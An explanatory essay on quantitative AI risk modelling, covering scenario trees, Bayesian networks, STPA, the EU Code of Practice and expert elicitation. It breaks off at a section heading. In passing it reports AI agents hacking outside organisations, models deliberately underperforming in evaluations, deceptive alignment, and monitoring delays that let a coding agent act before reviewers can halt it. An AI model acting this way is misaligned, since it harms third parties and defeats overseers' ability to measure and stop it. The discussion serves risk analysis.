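# Quantitative and modelling skills for AI risk analysis, and how to acquire them

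## What AI risk modelling is and who needs it

AI risk modelling means describing, step by step, how an AI system could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how large that harm would be. The resulting description, usually with numbers, is a risk model. The approach is new in AI but comes from older safety-critical industries, above all nuclear power, where the reactor study WASH-1400 established it in the 1970s. A company can use a risk model to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and a regulator can use one to judge that decision.

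Suppose a company has trained a new language model and must decide whether to release it. In testing, the model solves 70 per cent of a series of hacking exercises, where the previous model solved 40 per cent. These scores tell the company little about the harm that would follow from release, which also depends on how many criminals would use the model and whether they could already do the same work with existing tools. If most of them fail later, when they try to collect the money, even a model that solved every exercise might add little harm. A mediocre model could still add a great deal if it let ten times as many people try. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a source of risk, and none for the risk itself.

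### The parts of a risk model

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the new model's skill at hacking. Harm is the damage that results, in money, injuries or lives. A scenario is one specific sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. For example, a criminal group uses the new model to write an intrusion tool, breaks into a hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. A parameter is a quantity in the risk model that needs a value before anyone can calculate a result. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use four kinds: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from each success.

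In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The baseline, or risk without AI, is then 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million in expected damage a year. If the new model doubles the success rate, the figure rises to $20 million, and the extra $10 million is the uplift, the increase in risk that AI brings. If the model also draws in 200 new groups, the total becomes $60 million, although the model's score on the hacking exercises is the same in both cases.

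The 2 per cent is itself the product of three probabilities. Say that a group gets into the network in 20 per cent of its attempts, that 25 per cent of those break-ins reach valuable records, and that 40 per cent of those that reach the records do the full damage. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 gives 0.02. The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of one event given that another has happened. They are easy to confuse with ordinary probabilities. Groups reach the records in only 5 per cent of all attempts, and an analyst who used 5 per cent as the second number would count the difficulty of getting in twice and make the risk five times too small. Murray and colleagues quote a more general chain of the same form from Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone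 misuses it if it exists, and by the probability that harm follows if someone does.

Nobody knows any of these values exactly, so modellers usually replace a single number with a probability distribution, which gives the possible values and how likely each is. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range around it, and fit a distribution to the answers.

Such a distribution can combine two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, while aleatory uncertainty is natural variation, which remains even for someone who knows every parameter. Suppose exactly 4 per cent of attempts succeed, independently of one another. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, they will produce 40 successes on average, but natural variation means the count will fall between about 28 and 52 in roughly 95 per cent of years. If the analyst knows only that the success rate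 is between 1 and 10 per cent, the average itself could be anything from 10 to 100, and a good experiment could reduce that epistemic uncertainty. A decision-maker deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know which kind of uncertainty makes the range so wide.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI comes mostly from ignorance. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues expect much of this ignorance to last, since a system's behaviour in the laboratory doesn't guarantee how it will behave elsewhere.

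### Evaluations, safety cases and forecasts

Three other products of AI safety work resemble risk models. One is the capability evaluation, which measures what an AI system can do under test conditions. Touzet and colleagues treat its score as an input to a risk model, never the output, because the score is not in units of harm or likelihood. Even as an input, it must be used with care, since performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may reflect several abilities at once. Murray and colleagues want risk modelling to produce a different type of claim, for example that if an AI model scores above a certain level, one can be 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

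A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Its writer starts from that conclusion and works down to the claims that support it, whereas a risk modeller starts from the hazard and follows events in the order they would happen. Murray and colleagues see the two as complementary, because a company whose safety case argues that it has identified and estimated all key hazards can offer a risk model as evidence. They also describe their own method as more comprehensive and designed to map every possible scenario, though in practice it covers only a representative selection.

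The boundary is not sharp, because some researchers now put probabilities on the claims inside safety cases. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. Murray and colleagues concede that this problem partly affects their method too, but believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident conclusions. That seems optimistic, because simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result without reducing it.

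A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, often by a certain date. A skilled forecaster might put 5 per cent on a billion-dollar AI-assisted cyberattack next year without describing how the attack would happen. Even a good estimate would be little help to a company choosing between two safeguards, because it does not show how either would change the risk. In a risk model, each safeguard acts on a particular parameter, so the modeller can change that parameter and recalculate the risk. Forecasts often supply the inputs to these models.

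Much of this account rests on two papers by the same eight people at SaferAI, joined by a ninth author on the second, so agreement between the papers is not independent support. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, and they note that data on harm from AI are too scarce to test most models against real events.

### What the European rules require

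The most explicit demand for risk models comes from the European Union. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Most of the relevant developers have nevertheless signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

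Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must add any other systemic risk that it identifies. For each risk the Code then asks for the following:

- scenarios, in suitable number and detail (Measure 2.2);
- risk modelling that builds on those scenarios and uses "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3);
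- an estimate of the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4);
- a decision on whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for later gains in capability (Measure 4.1).

The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before placing the model on the market, it must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report must include the results of the risk modelling, the estimates with their justification, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. A separate measure requires the developer to forecast when it will have a model that crosses into the next tier of risk, and the forecast may be a probability distribution.

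"Risk modelling" has a narrower meaning in the Code than in the SaferAI papers. The Code's glossary, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. Estimating the risk is a separate duty and need not involve numbers. A developer may report a probability range and a range of damage in euros, or just a one-word score such as "moderate". The tiers used to decide whether a risk is acceptable must refer to capabilities, and may also refer to risk estimates. A signatory could therefore follow the wording without calculating an expected harm. The phrase "state-of-the-art" weighs against this reading, because the glossary places it beyond best practice, but Measure 3.3 does not name the methods that qualify. It also does not describe who should do the modelling, although an appendix lists indicative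 qualifications for model evaluation teams, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field.

It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will interpret these words. Its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, allow it to demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission has said it prefers to start with technical talks with developers.

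The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the regulator, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their specific duties under the Act.

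In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers models still in testing, because it exempts research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessment in response. It also describes an open letter urging the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations,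 fines and removal from the market. None of these accounts reports a fine, a recall or a ruling on whether a developer's risk model was good enough. So far the AI Office has asked questions about risk assessment but has not publicly set a standard for it.

### Other users

Companies can use risk models to find the bottleneck in a scenario, where a safeguard would do most good, and to decide which unknown quantity to test next. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test AI models but have no regulations to enforce. Their results reach ministers who must weigh AI against other dangers, and test scores can't be compared directly with measures of those dangers. To price a policy against damage from AI agents, an insurer must estimate the frequency and size of claims before there is much claims history. It must also consider whether one flaw in a widely used AI model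 could affect many customers in the same week.

### The tasks and the skills they need

Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps, which form the first six rows of the table below. A key risk indicator, in the fourth step, is a piece of evidence, such as a benchmark score, that experts can use to estimate a parameter. The last three rows add the work needed for a model to cover change over time, withstand criticism and influence a decision. One person rarely has every skill in the right-hand column, and Murray and colleagues note that few experts know both AI and a particular field of risk.

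| Task | What the modeller does | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the scenarios | Divides a field of risk by attacker, target and method, and selects representative cases | Knowledge of the field; structured scenario building |
| 2. Construct the model | Breaks each scenario into attackers, attempts, chances of success at each step, and damage | Causal reasoning; conditional probability |
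| 3. Quantify the baseline | Estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI | Data analysis; critical reading of incident records |
| 4. Choose key risk indicators | Decides which test results or other evidence bear on which parameters | Knowledge of AI evaluations and of measurement |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | Asks experts how each parameter would change at a given level of the indicator | Expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists); calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often events happen) |
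| 6. Combine the estimates | Fits distributions and runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) | Probability and statistics; programming |
| 7. Model change over time | Represents how attackers, defenders and AI capabilities respond to one another over months or years | Dynamic modelling and simulation; work with rival assumptions |
| 8. Check the model | Finds the inputs that drive the result, looks for errors and compares results with events | Sensitivity analysis; software testing; independent review |
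| 9. Communicate the result | Explains the estimate, its range and its assumptions to the person who must decide | Clear writing and charts; understanding of the decision |

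## Describing how a hazard leads to harm

A worry such as "AI will help criminals attack hospitals" is too vague to estimate, so the modeller first has to turn it into a chain of events, each definite enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. Touzet and colleagues list what a complete scenario needs: the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. The earlier example, in which a criminal group encrypts a hospital's patient records, still needs a safeguard and a final harm. Suppose the safeguard is the hospital's backups, and the harm is that the hospital cannot restore the records from them and turns patients away for a week.

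### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, the modeller puts the harm at the top and works backwards, placing the events that could produce it below. "Gates" join the levels. An AND gate means that every event beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

In the hospital example, the top event is a week without patient records. It needs an AND gate, because the attackers must encrypt the records and the backups must fail. Encrypting the records needs another AND gate, because the attackers must get into the network and then reach the records server. Suppose they can get in through either a stolen password or an out-of-date program, which go under an OR gate. The backups can fail because the attackers encrypt them too, or because nobody has ever tested them and they don't work, so these two causes go under another OR gate.

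The modeller can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This tree has four, and each combines one way in, the move to the records server, and one backup failure. A safeguard against stolen passwords blocks two of the four. A safeguard that keeps intruders away from the records server blocks all four, so it is the better one to consider first.

Where the AND and OR gates go in a fault tree matters. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight OR delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. In ordinary logic, AND is applied before OR, so amplification alone would destabilise the election, even if no fakes existed. Touzet and colleagues presumably mean that the fakes must exist,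 escape notice, and spread by one route or the other. Anyone who draws the gates has to choose between these readings, which a written description can leave open.

A fault tree covers one harm at a time, and in its basic form it doesn't show the order of events or what follows the harm. An event tree instead starts from a first event and works forwards through a series of yes-or-no questions. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving access). The first question is whether criminals adapt the model. If they do, the next is whether existing defences detect the new attacks and, if not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the outcome ranges from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

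An event tree shows how one starting event can lead to very different amounts of harm, and which safeguard would have stopped each path. Its weakness is that it covers only one starting event, so harm that starts another way needs another tree. Its yes-or-no branches also can't easily represent a defence that slows an attack without stopping it. Modellers often use an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain how each safeguard in it could fail. A bow-tie diagram shows both together, with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

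### Bayesian networks

Some events share a cause. A highly skilled group is more likely to get into the hospital's network and more likely to reach the records once inside, but in a simple tree nothing links the two steps. A Bayesian network can represent the link. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. The modeller adds a node for the attackers' skill and draws arrows from it to both steps. If investigators then learn that the group got in by a difficult route, the probability that it is skilled goes up, and so does the probability that it will reach the records.

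Each arrow into a node increases the number of probabilities the modeller must give, because the node needs one for every combination of its causes' values. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

Murray and colleagues model each scenario as a Bayesian network that contains small fault and event trees. They add a CHOICE gate to the usual AND and OR gates, for cases where several methods would work but an attacker can try only one because a second attempt would risk exposure.

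Arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so if attacks make money that pays for more attacks, the modeller has to repeat the variables for each period. Touzet and colleagues also warn that the diagram is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate. This applies equally to the arrows left out. For example, Murray and colleagues draw no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they would expect a higher chance to attract more people.

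They also identify a larger omission, which is that their present networks do not allow for inaccurate evaluations. If evaluators fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on its test scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this shared cause, if included, would outweigh any other parameter.

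### Accidents in which nothing fails

Fault trees focus on component failures, but a loss can occur while every component is working properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) points out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or system gives commands to a process and receives feedback on how the process responds.

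The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the system states (hazards) that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe (the controller takes it, fails to take it, or takes it at the wrong time), the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

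Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One of their concerns is that a 30-minute monitoring delay is long compared with how fast an agent acts. If a harmful change takes effect in five minutes, the order to halt comes 25 minutes too late, even if the monitor flags the change correctly and the reviewer responds at once. In the five-part form, the reviewer (controller) halts the agent (action) too late (type) when changes take effect faster than the monitor reports them (circumstances), so the company cannot prevent the damage (hazard). A fault tree with a box marked "monitor fails" would miss this, because the monitor worked correctly.

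Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to look for gaps in the planned system of control set out in published safety frameworks and legislation. They found four control actions with no named person or body to carry them out, including the power to pause or restrict a model. The documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have filled these roles without announcing it. A third method covers cases where ordinary variation in daily work slowly weakens safeguards and no single event marks the start.

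These qualitative methods identify hazards and requirements but don't estimate probabilities, so a company cannot use the results alone to decide which hazard to spend money on or whether the total risk is below a limit. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They defend the method on the grounds that it records each judgement, so others can challenge it.

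### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

All these techniques describe a scenario that somebody has already chosen. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and method, or "vector", and take the options for each from an existing list. The actors come from the research organisation RAND's five levels of cyber operation, which range from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are the US government's 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and the vectors are seven types of attack from a study of real incidents. This gives Murray and colleagues 560 combinations.

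*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SaferAI team reduced the number of scenarios. The team sorted the sectors into four groups, so that those in each group had similar weaknesses and similar attractions for attackers. It favoured attacks that have been common and removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. It also dropped near-duplicates and attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped to revise the list until nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

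Because of how the team selected its scenarios, the results don't show what share of cyberattack types AI makes worse. Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations that attackers choose for their money or data, and none covers transport or emergency services. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raise the risk, but the team had already excluded the attacks for which it expected no increase.

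Because the selection favours attacks that have happened before, it also tends to miss new kinds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles. They accepted the bias because they were looking only 12 months ahead, and novel attacks would probably be a small part of the total in that time. Within those 12 months, AI agents did hack into outside organisations, and none of the nine scenarios has an AI agent as the attacker.

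### A broader search

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead put breadth before detail, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their framework starts from the AI system. The assessor works through a long classification with four main branches: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what it can gain access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect.

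For each entry, the assessor imagines that feature at its highest plausible level, holds everything else constant, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm from both dangerous capabilities and poor performance on useful tasks. More thorough assessments examine pairs of features in the same way, since expert knowledge of computer security matters more in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

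The assessor then traces a path between the feature and the harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. The framework lists ways harm can spread or grow along the path. In one example, an AI system that makes medical diagnoses has a small bias. Small harms add up over many patients, hospitals that use similar models make the same mistakes, and medical practice adapts to the system until one group of patients is systematically worse off. SaferAI's chain of attack steps cannot represent a process like this.

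The estimates are correspondingly rough. Each scenario receives one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, most of them a factor of ten apart, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A summary gives the highest level found for each group of features. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that averaging cannot hide a serious risk. But an extra scenario can raise the maximum and never lower it, so a more thorough assessor will tend to report a higher risk level. The scores of two systems are therefore comparable only if the assessors put similar effort into both.

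Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. Analysts could use the two approaches in sequence, first searching broadly for scenarios and then applying the detailed method to the few that look worst. SaferAI's selection would then depend less on the past, but it would take more preparatory work.

### When to split a step and when to stop

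Murray and colleagues break down the chance of success in more detail than the other three kinds of parameter in each scenario. They use MITRE ATT&CK as a guide, a public catalogue that groups cyberattackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network. They include an aim as a step in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

They considered also drawing every route through a typical target's network, but decided against it because no single network is typical, data on particular networks are sparse, and experts could not have supplied all the estimates needed.

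Within these limits, they split a step if experts could estimate the parts more easily than the whole, or if AI would help with some parts more than others. They leave a step whole, or a proposed part out, in the following cases:

- data show how often the step succeeds, but not how attackers manage it;
- the attackers' methods are unknown or highly varied, as in state operations;
- the step nearly always succeeds, so more detail would hardly change the result;
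- the part would help the attackers but is not essential;
- an earlier step already counts the same kind of failure;
- different outcomes of the step would send the attack down different paths.

The first case is the easiest to get wrong, because more detail looks like more rigour. For example, incident records might show that groups get into a network in 20 per cent of attempts. A modeller who replaced that figure with separate guesses for stolen passwords and outdated software would have a more detailed model based on weaker evidence. The model would also leave out every other way in, which the 20 per cent figure covers.

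Splitting the path from hazard to harm into narrow steps makes each step easier to think about and shows where a safeguard would help. A narrow step can also correspond to a single test of an AI model. But Murray and colleagues recognise that experts estimating the same step may each imagine a different method. Their combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could actually happen.

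### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A critic commenting on SaferAI's summary of its method argued that cybersecurity experts would give better answers if someone simply described the new AI model and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. An expert thinking about the total can allow for effects that the chain of steps leaves out. Attacks multiply when they become profitable, defenders spend more when they are losing money, the easiest targets run out, and governments may intervene if the damage becomes very large.

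SaferAI answered that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The critic thought this a bad reason, because if experts agree on every narrow answer but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the answers fit together, and the organisers have settled that part themselves.

The authors also argued that experts who estimate a total may have different scenarios in mind without anyone noticing, and that a single total, like a bare forecast, gives a company little help in choosing between safeguards. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but admitted that these might not apply to their kind of model. They also acknowledged that their models hold defences constant and treat the parameters as independent. They would like to collect direct estimates of the total as well as estimates of the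 parts, and use the direct ones to check the detailed ones, but so far they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

The critic has the stronger argument about the accuracy of the total, because agreement in a workshop shows that people understood the question in the same way but doesn't show that they answered it correctly. The paper's argument about the choice of safeguards is strong, though it depends on the model having the right structure.

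An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would divide comparable experts at random into two groups and give them the same information about the same AI models. For, say, 20 kinds of attack, one group would estimate next year's total losses directly, while the other would answer narrow questions and a modeller would combine the answers into estimates. Both groups would register their answers, and a year later the researchers would compare the two sets of estimates with the recorded losses. They would need many kinds of attack because one good result could be luck.

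Such a test needs only the losses themselves, so it would avoid a difficulty that Murray and colleagues see in checking their models against real events. AI capabilities and attack statistics change together, so it is hard to say how much of a change in losses is due to AI. The test would not show whether the detailed model explains the losses correctly. For that, both groups would also have to predict how much a particular safeguard would reduce losses, and randomly chosen organisations would then adopt it while others did not. If the direct estimates were more accurate there too, there would be little reason left for splitting.

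### Knowledge of the field

Building a model takes knowledge of the field as well as the diagrams and the rules for splitting. SaferAI's first list of attack types included phishing, which is only one step in an attack, and the team needed cybersecurity experts to help turn the list into complete attacks. Someone who did not know the field could not have said which combinations were unrealistic, or whether a failure at one step merely repeated a failure at another. But an expert who does not know the method may count the same obstacle twice or put an OR where an AND belongs. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their framework needs specialists from several fields, and strongly recommend that a team carry it out.

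Misuse is easier to model than loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Misuse involves a human attacker with a recognisable aim and, at least in cybersecurity, there is a catalogue of steps and a record of past attacks. Carlucci and colleagues argue that SaferAI's kind of modelling fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide the path to harm into steps. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so the historical rate is zero, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature to provide the inputs.

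Researchers don't even agree on the top event of a fault tree for loss of control, because some use the term for a permanent loss of human oversight and others for a temporary departure from intended behaviour. An event tree needs a first event, which may not exist if oversight weakens gradually. SaferAI calculates uplift by comparison with a world without AI, and that comparison has no obvious equivalent for loss of control.

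Touzet and colleagues offer a bow-tie diagram with the loss of control over a powerful AI agent at its centre. One of the causes it lists is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The diagram doesn't break this cause into parts. An investigator could find out whether a criminal group had reached a records server, but the diagram gives no comparable sign that deceptive alignment has begun.

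Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect their method to work for loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Six months later, Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI, took the opposite view. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, since only catastrophes have a historical rate of zero. Smaller incidents, such as the intrusions by AI agents that the Commission is investigating, could provide evidence about the early steps, including how often an agent exceeds its instructions and how quickly people notice. They offer much less evidence about the later steps, in which an agent that nobody can stop goes on to cause large-scale harm.

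## Getting estimates from experts, data and AI systems

Once a scenario consists of definite steps, each step needs a number. These numbers come from records of past events, specialists and, since 2025, AI systems.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. To use one, an estimator must choose which past cases to count and what total to divide them by. If 30 of a country's 1,000 hospitals reported ransomware attacks last year, dividing 30 by 1,000 gives a 3 per cent chance that a given hospital reports an attack in a year. Estimating an attacker's chance of success requires a different total, the number of attempted attacks, including failures that nobody reported.

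Records of cybercrime seldom include failed attacks. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims hide attacks to protect their reputations and can report only the ones they notice. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. The SaferAI team drew on the press, government agencies, police, security companies and consultancies. It used figures up to about three years old, which suited a baseline without AI. However, ransoms and recovery costs can change greatly from year to year.

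One step in SaferAI's ransomware model is running the attackers' own code on a small company's computers. The team put the baseline chance of success at 50 per cent, with a range of 20 to 90, partly because 6 per cent of a security firm's alerts concerned a type of script that attackers often use. But this is a share of alerts, not of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed. The team also warned that the source material was weak.

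A record with no events can still help set an upper limit on an event's probability. If an attack has not happened in 20 years, its annual probability is unlikely to be above about 14 per cent, because at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of 20 years without an attack. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit of this kind. It sets no lower limit, and the upper limit holds only if conditions have stayed the same, which a new AI capability puts in doubt.

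### Wording the question

A good question names the event, its minimum size, the period and the assumptions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading general forecasters, for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). It then asked how that risk would change if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. If the institute had asked whether AI would "significantly" raise the risk, one expert could have said yes with 0.4 per cent in mind and another with 5 per cent.

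Experts can misread even a carefully written question. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to two panels of simulated experts, each run on a different AI model. For a question about the size of the ransom, the briefing stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that the payment is $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. But SaferAI's model already has a separate step for whether the victim pays, so starting from $165,000 would count the refusals twice and reduce the expected ransom per victim to $49,500. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the simulated experts' written reasoning. When they reworded the question to ask for the amount paid by those who pay, one panel's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI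 capability. Trying the questions on a few people or AI models and reading their reasoning takes little effort, and can reveal such faults before experts spend weeks on the real questions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who always gives the overall rate at which the events happen can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

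The Brier score measures both qualities together. For each question, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance that ten companies will suffer a break-in this year, and two of the companies do.

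| Forecaster | Estimates | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 per cent for every company | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50 per cent for four companies, including both victims, and 0 for the other six | 0.10 |
| Cleo | 90 per cent for two companies, one of them a victim, and 10 per cent for the other eight | 0.17 |

Ana and Ben are both well calibrated, but Ben has the better score because he narrowed down where the break-ins would be. Cleo identified one victim with great confidence but did worse than Ana, because two confident mistakes account for nearly all of her score. Ten questions are far too few for a reliable comparison, since one more break-in could change their ranking.

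For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the equivalent test uses ranges. If an expert gives many ranges and is 90 per cent confident in each, about 90 per cent of them should contain the true value.

### Running an elicitation

If experts meet to agree on an estimate, the most senior or most talkative person might decide the answer. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert sends in an estimate with reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually until the estimates converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months. A well-known study of five US nuclear plants, which Lorenz and Fritz cite, used several hundred experts over several years.

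SaferAI used a modified version called the IDEA protocol, after its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model and the background data alone, then makes a first estimate of every parameter and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the estimates, show the group the medians, and lead a discussion of the points on which the experts disagree most.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second estimate in private. Nobody has to change an answer, and the group doesn't have to agree.
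4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates and give the experts a chance to comment on the result.

For each parameter, the expert answers four questions in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the two bounds. The order makes the expert think about both extremes before giving a best guess. The fourth question replaces the usual request for, say, a 90 per cent range, which people tend to make too narrow. It also lets the organisers compare experts who have different ideas of "plausible". For example, two experts might both give a range of 20 to 45 per cent, but the one who is 60 per cent confident in it is much less certain than the one who is 95 per cent confident.

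The range should cover only epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the average success rate over many attacks. An expert who also allowed for natural variation between attacks would give a range that was too wide.

SaferAI gave every expert equal weight. The statistician Roger Cooke's method instead weights experts by their performance on test questions to which the organiser knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. If eight true answers fall outside the ranges, the expert is almost certainly overconfident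 and receives little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges receive more weight, since a very wide range is easy to get right but gives the organiser little information.

Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy on test questions instead of their reputation, so the test questions need to resemble the real ones. In AI risk, the organiser could ask how a new model will score on a benchmark, but someone who answers well may know little about how criminals behave. Weighting may also make little difference to the result. One well-known study used Cooke's method to combine 22 specialists' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz report that the weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the median with all experts weighted equally.

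AI researchers also use "elicitation" to mean getting an AI model to show everything it can do in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments uses the word in this second sense. The protocol affects the test scores that experts receive, so it complements IDEA and Cooke's method, which govern how experts use those scores.

### SaferAI's study of nine experts

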